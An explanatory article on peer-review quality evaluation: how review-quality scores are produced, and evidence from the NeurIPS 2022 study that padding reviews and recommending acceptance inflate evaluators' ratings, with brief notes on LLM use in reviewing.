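# How review length and paper scores bias human judgements of peer reviews, and whether language models could judge reviews more consistently

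## What does it mean to judge a peer review, and who needs such judgements?

In peer review, journals and conferences ask independent researchers to read a submitted paper and advise on whether to publish it. Each of these reviewers writes a report on the paper, called a review. Reviews vary a lot in usefulness. One reviewer finds the gap in a proof, while another writes two paragraphs that would fit any paper in the field. Editors, conference organisers and people who study peer review therefore often want to know how good a given review is, and they usually ask someone to score it. For some decades, researchers have studied whether those scores can be trusted, first at medical journals and more recently at machine-learning conferences.

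### From submission to decision

In computer science, unlike in most fields, conferences review full papers and often rank above journals as places to publish. NeurIPS is one of the leading conferences in machine learning. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, about a quarter.

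NeurIPS (2026) describes its review procedure in the Main Track Handbook. Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. A reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions, and rates the work from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer then gives a paper score, an overall number from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) that amounts to a recommendation.

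A meta-reviewer, whom NeurIPS calls an area chair, oversees the reviewers. The area chair chases late reviews, asks reviewers to improve poor ones, and writes a meta-review that weighs the reviews against each other and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs check that decisions are consistent across area chairs. The 2026 timetable was tight, with four weeks for reviewing, five days for authors to write a first reply, and two weeks for discussion. NeurIPS (2026) gives these dates in the guidelines for a sister track that shares the timetable.

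At a journal, an editor does the meta-reviewer's job, and there is usually no common deadline. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports...* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) describes the process at three biology and medical journals. The editor finds reviewers through suggestions from the authors or other reviewers, a literature search or personal knowledge. Each reviewer chooses one of six recommendations, from acceptance without revision to rejection as scientifically unsound. One of the six is to postpone the decision until the authors have made major revisions. At NeurIPS, by contrast, authors may reply to their reviewers but may not submit a revised paper during the discussion.

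All of this is judgement of the paper. Judging the review is a different task, done by an evaluator, who gives the review a quality score. An excellent review can recommend rejection, and a review that recommends accepting a fine paper can still be worthless if it gives the editor no reasons. In a study by Kowalczuk and colleagues, two members of the editorial staff scored 800 reviews. Reviewers whom authors had suggested scored about as well as the others, but were much more likely to recommend acceptance. At two of the journals, about two-thirds of them recommended acceptance and only 2–5% recommended rejection.

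### Who wants the scores

The most direct use of such judgements is to reward good reviewers and screen out bad ones. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NeurIPS, which honours "Top Reviewers", generally based on meta-reviewers' ratings. It also cites a European Science Foundation survey of 30 research funders, in which over 60% routinely rated every review. Some funders discard the reviews they rate poorly and keep a note on the reviewer.

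Penalties have grown since then. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the conference reserved the right in 2025 to reject papers by reviewers whose own reviews area chairs had flagged as particularly poor. It kept the rule for 2026 as a last resort, after a warning and a check by the program chairs. A mistaken judgement of a review can therefore now lead to the rejection of an unrelated paper by the reviewer. ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for conferences in computational linguistics, has let authors report faulty reviews since October 2024. Authors typically complain that a review is rude, or that it calls the work "not novel" without citing a reference. The area chair decides whether the complaint has merit.

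Experiments on peer review also use quality scores to measure their results. To test whether training improves reviewers, for example, a journal can train a random half of them and have evaluators score the reviews from both halves. In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues gathered 22 randomised trials of changes to reviewing at biomedical journals, many of which used such scores. Training did not raise the quality of reviews, but telling reviewers that others would learn their names raised it by 0.14 of a standard deviation. A modest bias in the scoring could produce or hide an effect that small.

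The third, newer use is comparing reviews written by AI with reviews written by people. Goldberg and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 review papers, then asked the papers' authors to compare its reviews with the human ones they had received. The authors rated GPT-4's reviews as more helpful than some of the human reviews. GPT-4's reviews may have been better, but they may also have been longer or kinder, both of which turn out to raise scores.

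### A questionnaire without an answer key

The best-known tool for scoring reviews is the Review Quality Instrument, which Susan van Rooyen, Nick Black and Fiona Godlee published in 1999 after work at the *British Medical Journal*. It is a short questionnaire. In the eight-question version that Kowalczuk and colleagues reprinted, an evaluator marks from 1 to 5 how far the reviewer:

- discussed the importance of the research question
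- discussed the paper's originality
- identified the strengths and weaknesses of the method
- made useful comments on the writing, tables and figures
- was constructive
- backed up comments with examples from the paper
- commented on the authors' interpretation of their results
- kept a courteous tone

The overall score is the mean of the first seven answers and excludes tone. Several questions are about whether the reviewer covered a topic, and the top mark often goes to a reviewer who "discussed extensively". Almost none of the questions depend on whether the reviewer was right, so a long, orderly review could score fairly well even if it was mistaken.

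Researchers who run trials tend to treat scores like these as a "gold standard" when they come from editors or fellow reviewers. In medicine, the phrase means the best available test for a condition, which doctors use to check other tests. A tissue biopsy can play that role for a quick scan because it examines the disease more directly. An editor's rating of a review is another opinion, though usually an informed one, and not a more direct measure of the review's quality.

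Superchi, González and colleagues (2019), in *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, identified 24 tools from biomedical research, including the Review Quality Instrument. None came with a definition of "quality", and no one had properly checked any of them against an outside criterion. The closest attempt was at a radiology journal, where the tool's developers compared one editor's grades with the editor-in-chief's.

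Some of the same researchers then wrote their own definition. *Development of ARCADIA* (Superchi, Hren and colleagues, 2020) defines the quality of a review as the extent to which it helps editors reach an informed and unbiased decision and helps authors improve the manuscript. The researchers showed an early wording to biomedical editors and authors, and 84% agreed with it. The definition is sensible, but nobody can observe how much a review helped. Measuring that would require knowing what the editor would have decided without the review, and whether that decision would have been worse.

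Whether a review is helpful also depends on whom it is meant to help. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* that authors want acceptance and useful feedback, while editors want to pick out sound papers that suit the venue. The ARCADIA survey found a slight sign of this difference. Among 20 possible ingredients of a good review, detail and thoroughness ranked 11th in editors' ratings and 16th in authors' ratings. If a review serves one group well and the other badly, it has no single correct score until someone decides how to weigh the two groups' needs.

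There are other ways to measure the quality of a review, but each has a weakness. Citations to the published paper take years to accumulate and depend heavily on how fashionable the topic is. Counting features of the text, such as requests for changes or references to specific figures, gives repeatable numbers, but somebody still has to show that the features matter. Goldberg and colleagues describe what is probably the closest thing to an answer key, a 1998 study at a medical journal. The researchers invented a manuscript, planted flaws in it and sent it out for review. Editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that caught more of the flaws, so the ratings do contain information, at least about how well reviewers catch errors in a made-up paper.

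### The NeurIPS 2022 study

Most of what is known about the reliability of review-quality scores at machine-learning conferences comes from a study by Goldberg and colleagues. In July and August 2022 they invited people involved in that year's NeurIPS to judge its reviews, and recruited 7,740 evaluators in four roles.

| Role | What they evaluated | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-reviewers | Reviews of one paper they oversaw | 493 |
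| Paper reviewers | The other reviews of one paper they had reviewed | 2,395 |
| Authors | All reviews of up to two of their own papers | 3,429 |
| External reviewers | All reviews of one paper they had not handled, in an area they knew | 1,423 |

Together they completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews, about two and a half per review. The researchers assigned papers so that several people would judge the same review, which made it possible to measure how much the evaluators agreed. Each evaluator received the review together with the paper. The authors among them had already read their reviews but did not yet know whether the conference would accept their papers.

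The main question was an overall quality score from 1 to 7. The complete form is in an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, and it has a description for every step of the scale. A 1 is for a generic review that would suit any paper, or for one that is short and dismissive. A 4 is an acceptable review in which nothing stands out. A 7 is for a review that helps the authors improve the paper in a non-trivial way, or that contributes a unique piece of information crucial to the decision. Four statements followed, and evaluators marked their agreement with each on a five-point scale from −2 to 2:

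- *Understanding:* the reviewer adequately understood the paper.
- *Coverage:* the review deals with all the required aspects, such as soundness, presentation and contribution.
- *Substantiation:* the reviewer supported the judgements well.
- *Constructiveness:* the authors get feedback they can use.

Overall scores were spread evenly around a median of 4. Evaluators were more generous on the four statements, where most of their marks were positive.

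Taking part was voluntary and unpaid, and the scores had no consequences for the reviewers or the papers. People who agree to grade reviews for nothing may not be typical. About three in five of the conference's meta-reviewers evaluated reviews of papers they oversaw, but fewer than one in four reviewers did the equivalent. Evaluators might also take more care if a colleague's award depended on the result, as Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody had a reason to cheat, so the study could not show whether friends would trade high scores if those led to prizes or promotion.

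### Four things that can be wrong with a score

Suppose we knew the true quality of two reviews of the same paper, and on the seven-point scale review A deserved a 5 and review B a 4. An evaluator, Maya, takes a point off every review. If this were her only bias, she would give A a 4 and B a 3. Her constant deduction is a *severity offset*, and it does no harm unless someone compares her score for one review with a more lenient colleague's score for another.

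But Maya is tired when she reads A and misses its best comment, so A loses another point. Now both reviews have a 3. This is *random noise*, and on a different day the error could have favoured A. Finally, the reviewer who wrote B has pasted in the paper's abstract. It adds nothing, but it makes the review look thorough, and Maya gives B an extra point for it. This is *bias*, an error in a predictable direction caused by something that shouldn't count. A ends up with 3 and B with 4, even though A is the better review.

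Averaging the scores of a hundred evaluators would reduce random error, but not a bias they all share. Harsh and mild graders would cancel out, as would good and bad days, so A would average close to its proper 5. But if everyone were as impressed by the pasted abstract as Maya was, B would average 5 as well.

*Validity* is the broader question of whether the score measures what it should, which here is the usefulness of the review. Agreement among evaluators doesn't guarantee it. If all hundred evaluators had graded only courtesy, they might have given 2 to a blunt but perceptive review A and 6 to B, with hardly any noise. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of evaluators who all assign the middle score, which makes their scores consistent but useless. An LLM judge, meaning a large language model instructed or trained to score reviews, could likewise return the same number every time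 while grading the wrong thing.

The simple model that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to their data has the same parts as Maya's scores:

score = quality of the review + evaluator's severity offset + whatever is left over

They are right to put "objective quality" in quotation marks. In practice, this first term is what a review's scores have in common after the model removes the offsets, so it would include the extra point that everyone gave B.

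### Three statistics

*Win probability* is the share of all pairs, with one score from each of two groups, in which the first group's score is higher, counting ties as half. If padded reviews score 5 and 4 and plain ones score 4 and 3, the padded group wins three of the four pairs and ties the other, so its win probability is 3.5/4, or about 0.88. If the groups did not differ, it would be 0.5. The measure reflects how often one group scores higher but gives little information about the margin. Goldberg and colleagues write it as τ, although that letter usually stands for something else.

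*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. It is the number of pairs of items that both sets put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one evaluator ranks three reviews A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Tau ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders. Tied scores need an adjustment. A severity offset doesn't affect tau, because taking a point off every score leaves the order unchanged.

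*Kappa* measures how often two raters give the same marks, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two editors each label 80 out of 100 reviews "good" and the rest "poor". If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 84, that is 16 more than chance out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.5. On a longer scale, such as the five points of the Review Quality Instrument, researchers often use a weighted version that counts close scores as partial agreement. Unlike Kendall's tau, kappa usually drops when one rater is harsher than the other, so two evaluators can rank reviews identically and still have a low kappa.

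## Does useless extra text raise a review's quality score?

People who rate reviews tend to prefer long ones. In *Analysis of Reviews for CVPR 2012*, Khosla, Hoiem and Belongie (2013) surveyed authors at a large computer vision conference about the quality of their reviewers. The surveyed authors found longer reviews slightly more helpful, according to Goldberg and colleagues. *Rating quality of reviews after fact* (2016) reports a similar pattern for NAACL 2013, a computational linguistics conference, where authors looked back at about 397 reviews of their papers. The reviews they considered informative averaged about 320 words, and the uninformative ones about 280.

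Kühne, Böhm and Yue (2010), in *Reviewing the Reviewers*, surveyed 39 authors at a conference on embedded systems on 175 reviews. These authors thought over a quarter of the reviews were too short and hardly any were too long. Length correlated at 0.50 with "its respective rating", or 0.43 after allowing for the paper score. That phrase may refer to the authors' verdict on the length itself rather than on the quality of the review.

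### Why these surveys cannot settle it

A correlation between review length and quality score could mean that length is a useful cue to quality or that it biases evaluators. Suppose careful reviewers write 600 words and hurried ones write 250, and the long reviews score 5 while the short ones score 4. One explanation is that evaluators ignore length and the careful reviews are a point better. Another is that the reviews are equally good and evaluators add a point for length. A survey would find the same correlation in either case.

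Researchers can adjust for other measured differences between long and short reviews. But they most need to adjust for each review's true quality, which the ratings were supposed to measure.

Paper scores also make the effect of length harder to measure, because critical reviews can be longer. *Investigating the quality of reviews, reviewers and their expertise for CHI2023* (2023) reports that reviews recommending rejection at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, averaged 558 words, against 460 for those recommending acceptance. The longest reviews, at 638 words, came from reviewers torn between rejecting a paper and asking for a revision. If authors dislike critical reviews and critical reviews are long, a weak correlation between length and authors' ratings could understate their preference for longer reviews.

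An experimenter can avoid these problems by taking a single review, changing only its length, and randomly assigning readers to the versions. Goldberg and colleagues did this as part of their NeurIPS 2022 study.

### Padding ten reviews

They chose ten papers on topics that many of their volunteers knew well, and picked one review of each at random. Then they wrote a longer version of each review by hand, trying not to improve it. They started each section by stating its purpose, repeated the summary further down, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as sentences, and copied in the paper's abstract. The original reviews were roughly 200–300 words long (mean 268), and the padded ones were 600–850 words (mean 755).

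The preprint by Goldberg and colleagues includes the original and padded versions of two of the ten reviews. In one original, the reviewer introduces an objection with just the words "Training efficiency." In the padded version, this becomes "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." Both padded reviews end with a long paragraph that begins "All in all" and restates the summary, criticisms and scores.

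The researchers reworded the abstracts lightly, mostly by adding phrases such as "the paper claims to". In one review they missed a pronoun, so the reviewer appears to call the paper's method "our approach". An evaluator reading closely could have noticed something odd.

The evaluators were 458 of the study's external reviewers, 334 of whom had served as reviewers on other papers and 124 as meta-reviewers. None had seen the original reviews, so the researchers could substitute a padded one without anyone noticing. Each evaluator received one of the ten papers and, at random, either the short or the long version of the chosen review. They filled in the usual form, which had an overall score from 1 to 7 and four statements. They knew the research was about how people evaluate reviews, but the researchers did not mention length.

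### Counting the wins

About 23 people scored each version of each review. The researchers compared every score for a long version with every score for the short version of the same review, which gave over 500 pairs per review. They then pooled the pairs from all ten:

win probability = (pairs in which the long version scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

If one review's short version scored 3, 4 and 4 and its long version 4, 4 and 5, the long version would win five of the nine pairs and tie the other four. Counting each tie as half a win, its win probability would be (5 + 2)/9, or about 0.78.

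Each pair contains a plain and a padded version of the same review, so both start from the same quality.

A win probability above 0.5 could still be luck if the more generous evaluators happened to get the long versions. To check, the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the labels "long" and "short" among each review's evaluators 20,000 times, recalculating the win probability each time. If padding made no difference, the labels would be arbitrary and the real result would look much like the shuffled ones.

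### What the padding was worth

The padded reviews had a mean overall score of 4.29 and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56 points. (The preprint's abstract has "nearly 0.5", but its results table has 0.56.) The padded version's win probability was 0.64. Ties count as half a win, so the share of pairs it won was 28 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 produced a win probability that far from 0.5.

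| Score | Evaluators | Win probability | 95% interval | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 7) | All 458 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.56 |
| Overall (1 to 7) | 334 reviewers | 0.65 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.58 |
| Overall (1 to 7) | 124 meta-reviewers | 0.61 | 0.52–0.71 | 0.39 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.71 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.37 |
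| Substantiation (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.59 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.31 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | All 458 | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.25 |

The result for meta-reviewers, who read a great many reviews, is a little lower than for reviewers, but there were only 124 meta-reviewers and the two intervals overlap almost completely. Meta-reviewers may be slightly less influenced by useless extra text, or no different.

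Padding raised scores by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, which is large compared with the differences between most reviews. In the simple model that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to the scores from their main study, review quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so the effect of padding is nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation. If quality follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, an extra 0.56 points would move a review from the middle to above roughly three in four of the others.

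The effect is also large compared with the improvements that trials of peer review try to detect. A win probability of 0.64 corresponds roughly to half a standard deviation. Bruce and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, less than a third as large, from telling reviewers that others would learn their names. The bias in such a trial would normally be smaller than it was here, because few real changes to reviewing would nearly triple the length of a review.

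### Was the padding really useless?

The argument depends on the added text being worthless. If it improved the reviews, evaluators were right to score them higher. The researchers themselves judged that the text did not improve them. Readers can check this only for the two printed pairs, because the other eight papers were not accepted and their reviews are not public.

Judging by those two, the most doubtful case is Coverage. The form's guidance for this statement is that the review "adequately comments on Soundness, Presentation, and Contribution of the paper". In the original reviews, these three appear only as ratings in a list at the end, such as "Soundness: 3 good". The padded versions also repeat the ratings, as good or fair, in a sentence that adds nothing to the list. Even so, an evaluator who took the form literally could reasonably have decided that the padded review commented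 on soundness and the original did not.

This probably explains some of the unusually large shift in Coverage. The difference of 0.83 is about 20% of that scale's range, compared with 6% to 9% for the overall score and the other three statements.

It can't easily explain the rest. The scores for Substantiation and Constructiveness also rose, even though repeating a criticism doesn't support it any further and announcing a list of questions gives the authors no advice. Evaluators seem to have formed a better general impression of the long reviews and let it influence their other answers.

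Understanding changed least of the four, although one would expect it to change a lot if evaluators had mistaken the copied abstracts for detailed summaries by reviewers who understood the paper. Perhaps the evaluators, who had the paper in front of them, recognised the abstract, or perhaps they skimmed it.

It is more plausible that the padding made the reviews easier to read. In one printed example, the padded version breaks up a dense paragraph of objections labelled (1a), (1b), (1c), (2a) and (2b). Both padded reviews have signposts throughout, and their closing paragraphs connect the criticisms to the final recommendation, a connection that readers of the originals have to make themselves. These changes might help someone new to the paper. The experiment therefore tested extra words, signposts and repeated verdicts together, and its results can't show how much each contributed. To separate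 them, one could add the same number of words without headings or signposts, or add the signposts and cut words elsewhere.

However, the padding made evaluators read almost three times as much text to find the same few objections, and a strict evaluator might have taken a point off for that. If the padded reviews deserved slightly lower scores than the originals, the bias was larger than 0.56.

The form may have encouraged evaluators to value length, since its example of a review deserving the lowest score was short and dismissive. Evaluators who had just read that example may have judged a 250-word review more harshly. The effect might have been smaller if the form hadn't mentioned shortness, or had warned against padding.

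None of this seems enough to overturn the result. Most of the added text was clearly useless to anyone who had the paper, and adding the text raised every score on the form.

### Ten reviews from one conference

The trial was large, with 458 evaluators, but it used only ten reviews. To calculate the interval of 0.60 to 0.69, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the evaluators who had scored each review and took the middle 95% of the results. Because they kept the same ten reviews throughout, the interval covers uncertainty from the choice of evaluators but not from the choice of reviews. Ten other reviews, padded by someone with a different style, might have given a figure outside it.

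The ten original reviews were also fairly short. Rieck's *A short analysis of ICLR 2020 reviews* reports a median length of 338 words at ICLR 2020, another machine-learning conference. A 268-word review can look thin, and padding may help mainly by removing that impression. A commenter on *Rating quality of reviews after fact* recalls that the chair of PLDI 2016, a conference on programming languages, pushed reviewers to write at least 500 words. Every review in the trial fell below that minimum before padding and met it afterward. Adding 500 words of filler to a 900-word review might not help, or might annoy readers. Goldberg and colleagues tested only one amount of padding per review, so their data can't show where the benefit stops.

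What counts as a short review also depends on the field. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) reports that reviews of Swiss grant proposals averaged 928 words in the social sciences and humanities, but 573 in mathematics. Mathematicians might therefore be more suspicious of a page of preamble than historians, who would expect it. I doubt the bias disappears entirely outside machine learning, but its size could easily differ.

 

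Evaluators who see a lot of smooth, wordy text may also have learned to distrust it since 2022. The evaluators here scored these reviews a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when padding a review still took some effort. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial AI-text detector on reviews from ICML 2026, also a leading machine-learning conference. It estimated that people wrote only 52% of reviews without AI even where the conference banned LLMs, and 37% where it allowed limited use. *WarrantScore* (2026) repeats the comparison of original and lengthened reviews with automatic measures instead of human evaluators.

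### Evaluators who know the paper

In practice, the people who judge a review are usually the paper's area chair, its other reviewers or its authors. Goldberg and colleagues had to exclude all three groups because those people had already seen the real reviews, and they name this as a limitation.

The effect may well be weaker among insiders. An author would recognise her own abstract at once and know that she had learned nothing from it. A fellow reviewer who had spent a day on the paper could check the review against the flaws he had found. An outsider without such a list has more reason to rely on how thorough the review looks.

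But an area chair who knows a paper well may still skim its reviews when handling a dozen papers on a deadline, and length is visible at a glance. The authors whom Kühne and colleagues surveyed knew their papers as well as anyone could, and they hardly ever complained that a review was too long. However, they were judging ordinary reviews, which seldom contain 500 words of filler. A conference could settle the question by padding a few reviews before releasing them to anyone, but few organisers would agree to waste real authors' time during a real decision.

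### When length does mean something

Evaluators might have learned to reward length because longer reviews are usually better. A reviewer who has found six problems in a paper needs more space to describe them than one who has found a single problem.

The best evidence for this comes from a study that didn't use evaluators' ratings. In *On The Peer Review Reports*, Maddi and Miotti (2024) looked at whether papers with longer reviews later received more citations. They sorted the reviews of 57,482 published papers from Publons, a website where researchers record their reviewing, into five groups by length. They then compared the papers' citations, controlling for the journal's impact factor, discipline, year, funding, open access and international collaboration. Papers whose reviews had 947 words or more received more citations. Maddi and Miotti's explanation is that reviewers who write long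 reviews request many changes, which improve the paper.

Nobody who cited these papers is likely to have been impressed by the length of a review, so length bias can't explain the result. But reviewers may write more about papers they find promising, in which case the paper's quality would explain both the long review and the citations. All the papers had been accepted, so the data contain no long reviews that led to rejection. Reviewers chose what to record on Publons and may have left out work they weren't proud of. For most papers the database had only one review and didn't record whether it came from the first round or a later one. Maddi and Miotti discuss most of these problems and call their results preliminary. They were less careful in the abstract of an earlier version, *On the peer review reports* (2023), where they wrote "in-depth (longer)" as if the two words meant the same thing.

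Even taken at face value, Maddi and Miotti's result does little to justify the NeurIPS evaluators' preference for longer reviews. They found no clear link between length and citations below 947 words, a length that only about one review in ten reached. All the reviews in the NeurIPS trial were shorter than that. The evaluators gave higher scores when padding lengthened reviews from about 270 words to about 750, a range in which even genuine extra text had no clear link with citations. The comparison is loose because Maddi and Miotti studied journals in many fields, not NeurIPS, but it suggests that length is a poor guide to quality among reviews of ordinary length.

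The two findings are compatible, because long reviews can be better on average while evaluators also overrate them. An evaluator with no time to check a review might do better by considering its length than by guessing, as long as reviewers have no reason to pad. Once they do, length becomes a less reliable cue, because adding words is much easier than finding another flaw. One commenter on the NAACL post noted that reviewers can reach any word count by listing typos or missing citations to their own work.

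Randomisation doesn't isolate the effect of length if other features of the reviews change too. Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some of the reviewers either to a policy that let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their writing, or to one that banned LLMs. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of the difference. The policy caused the higher ratings, but reviewers may have used the LLMs to explain their points more fully or just to make the same points in more words. Finding out would require trimming the polished reviews to their former length without removing any substance, then asking area chairs to rate them again.

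## Does the score a review gives the paper change how the review is judged?

It does when the paper's own authors judge the review. In the NeurIPS 2022 study, Goldberg and colleagues compared each review's quality scores with the score the reviewer had given the paper, which at the time ran from 1 to 10. Authors rated a review higher the more strongly it recommended acceptance. Ratings from meta-reviewers, fellow reviewers and external reviewers showed no strong trend with the paper score.

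The trend among authors doesn't prove bias by itself. Reviewers who recommend rejection may write worse reviews, perhaps because they gave up on the paper early. Authors with weak papers, who receive most of the low scores, may also rate reviews more harshly in general. To rule out such explanations, the researchers compared matched pairs of reviews. They call the remaining effect author-outcome bias.

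### One author, two reviews

Each pair had one review recommending "weak accept" or better and one recommending "weak reject" or worse. It also had to meet three conditions:

- The same author had rated both reviews, and both were about the same paper. This removes differences between generous and strict authors, and between good and bad papers.
- The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one, which limits length bias.
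- At least two non-authors had evaluated each review, and their average overall scores for the two reviews were within a point of each other. This is the control for quality.

For example, an author might rate a 400-word "weak accept" review and a 550-word "weak reject" review, which non-authors rated 4.5 and 4 on average. The lengths differ by a factor of about 1.4 and the averages by half a point, so the pair qualifies. Only 418 pairs met all the conditions, although 3,429 authors took part.

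Within these pairs, the "accept" reviews had a win probability of 0.82, far above the 0.64 for padded reviews. Goldberg and colleagues report that the "accept" reviews averaged 4.65 on the seven-point scale and the "reject" reviews 3.24. On that scale, 3 means the review has a serious flaw or limited insight, and 5 means it is helpful and stands out in some respects.

| Score | Win probability | 95% interval | Difference in means |
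|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 7) | 0.82 | 0.79–0.85 | 1.41 |
| Substantiation (−2 to 2) | 0.80 | 0.76–0.83 | 1.28 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.81 | 1.12 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | 0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 1.15 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | 0.76 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.97 |

The overall gap is two and a half times the effect of padding. Padding affected Coverage most, but here the gap is largest for Substantiation and smallest for Coverage. That makes sense, because under the form's guidance, Substantiation depends on whether the reviewer's objective arguments are correct, which an author and a critic are likely to dispute.

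The coverage score still moved by almost a quarter of its range. A "reject" review that lists few strengths might deserve a slightly lower mark, since the form asks for comments on strengths as well as weaknesses. But if one review covered so much less than another, it is hard to see why non-authors would find them about equally good overall. Authors annoyed by a "reject" review probably marked it down on everything.

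### Did the recommendation cause the gap?

Recommendations were not randomly assigned to reviews, so the analysis depends on how well the matching worked. Its control for quality is also weak. Goldberg and colleagues describe the non-author scores as a proxy for true quality, but by the variances in their own model, the average of two such scores contains about as much error as real variation between reviews. Two reviews with the same average could easily differ by a point in true quality.

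Errors of that kind go in both directions, though, so they would produce a consistent gap in favour of "accept" reviews only if those reviews were better to begin with. In that case, matching on a noisy measure would remove only part of the real difference, roughly half with this much noise. For the remaining half to reach 1.41 points, "accept" reviews would have to be almost three points better on average on a 1-to-7 scale. Non-authors would have noticed a difference that large, since their individual errors should mostly cancel over thousands of evaluations, but they showed no strong trend.

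The two reviews in a matched pair could also differ by up to a point in their non-author averages. Even if the "accept" review had been a full point higher in every pair, that would leave 0.41 points unexplained, and it was probably lower in some pairs.

So poor matching can't easily explain the gap. The fate of the paper can't explain it either, because both reviews in each pair were about the same paper. The authors may have resented the score, the criticism or the tone. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that reviewers who give higher ratings write more about strengths and less about weaknesses, so two reviews of equal length can contain very different amounts of criticism. The matching didn't control for this or for tone.

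### Perhaps the authors are right

Authors know their paper better than anyone else. If a reviewer recommends rejection because of a supposedly missing experiment that is in the appendix, the author will spot the mistake, while an outsider may find the criticism convincing. The author would then be right to give the review a low rating.

Such mistakes are common. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, had an LLM check reviewers' concrete criticisms at NeurIPS 2021 against the papers. It found that the papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the criticisms. That may be an overestimate, since the researchers used the final versions of the papers, and authors may have added material in response to the reviews. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, authors still have many mistaken criticisms to be annoyed about, and a reviewer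 who makes more criticisms has more chances to be wrong.

To account for the gap, however, serious mistakes would have to be much more common in "reject" reviews, and non-authors would have to miss them. Many of the non-authors were fellow reviewers and meta-reviewers who had handled the same paper. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence against this explanation. It used AI to annotate 4,244 reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023, and found very little correlation between the score a reviewer gave and how correct, complete or well substantiated the review was. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an AI annotator could miss the same subtle errors as a human outsider. But reviewers can also misunderstand a paper in its favour, and an author has much less reason to mark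 a review down for that.

Complaints about reviews similarly reflect both real faults and hurt feelings. The program chairs of ACL (2023), a leading computational linguistics conference, let authors flag reviews for specific problems. Authors flagged 12.9% of reviews, most often for dismissing the work with a phrase such as "not novel" or "too simple". Comments from area chairs suggest that many complaints were not fully justified.

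Reviewers at ACL scored papers on soundness and on excitement. At least one of the two scores was 3 or less in 95% of the flagged reviews, compared with about 72% of the reviews that nobody flagged. Low scores make complaints more likely, but by less than the 95% alone would lead one to think.

The statistical model in ACL's full report links low review scores to more complaints from authors. With the scores held constant, longer reasons to reject made no clear difference, but longer reasons to accept went with fewer complaints. ACL's short public summary says that authors complain most about reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject, but the model supports only the part about scores. Authors may mind a low score and a lack of praise more than the amount of criticism.

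In the same model, complaints were more common about reviewers who revised their review or joined the discussion. The chairs took this to mean that harder-working reviewers attract more complaints, but the complaints may equally have prompted the reviewers to respond.

Researchers may soon be able to check how many complaints are justified. In 2026 the ACL Rolling Review Data Collection, which collects peer reviews for research, changed its protocol to include the problems that authors flag. Until someone checks, the most reasonable view is that authors' better knowledge explains some of the 1.41 points, but probably not most.

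### Earlier surveys

Researchers had noticed the pattern long before 2022. Khosla and colleagues found it among computer vision authors, and Kühne and colleagues found it in their survey of computer science authors. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2002 medical study in which authors' satisfaction rose strongly with acceptance but was not associated with the quality of the review. It also quotes the organisers of PAM 2007, a computer networking conference that tried author feedback on reviews. Some committee members compared this feedback to students' ratings of their teachers. The organisers thought it could identify exceptional or problematic reviewers, but they weren't sure how to make it a regular part of conferences.

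Some of the differences are very large. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* uses ratings from SciRev, a website where authors describe their experiences with journals. On a scale from 0 to 5, authors whose papers were accepted gave the process an average of 4.0, and those whose papers were rejected gave it 2.2. The gap was still about two points after the researchers controlled for waiting times and the number of review rounds. But these authors rated the whole process after the decision, and a rejection is a large part of that experience.

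The difference was smaller in *A method for the madness*, an international survey of authors in health professions education. Those whose first-choice journal had accepted their manuscript gave the reviewers' feedback an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.8 from the rest. Authors were also more likely to feel that feedback had improved their paper if they considered the reviewers knowledgeable and, especially, constructive. This may not show that review quality matters too, because the authors judged constructiveness themselves, and the NeurIPS authors gave "accept" reviews much higher marks for constructiveness than "reject" reviews that non-authors considered about as good.

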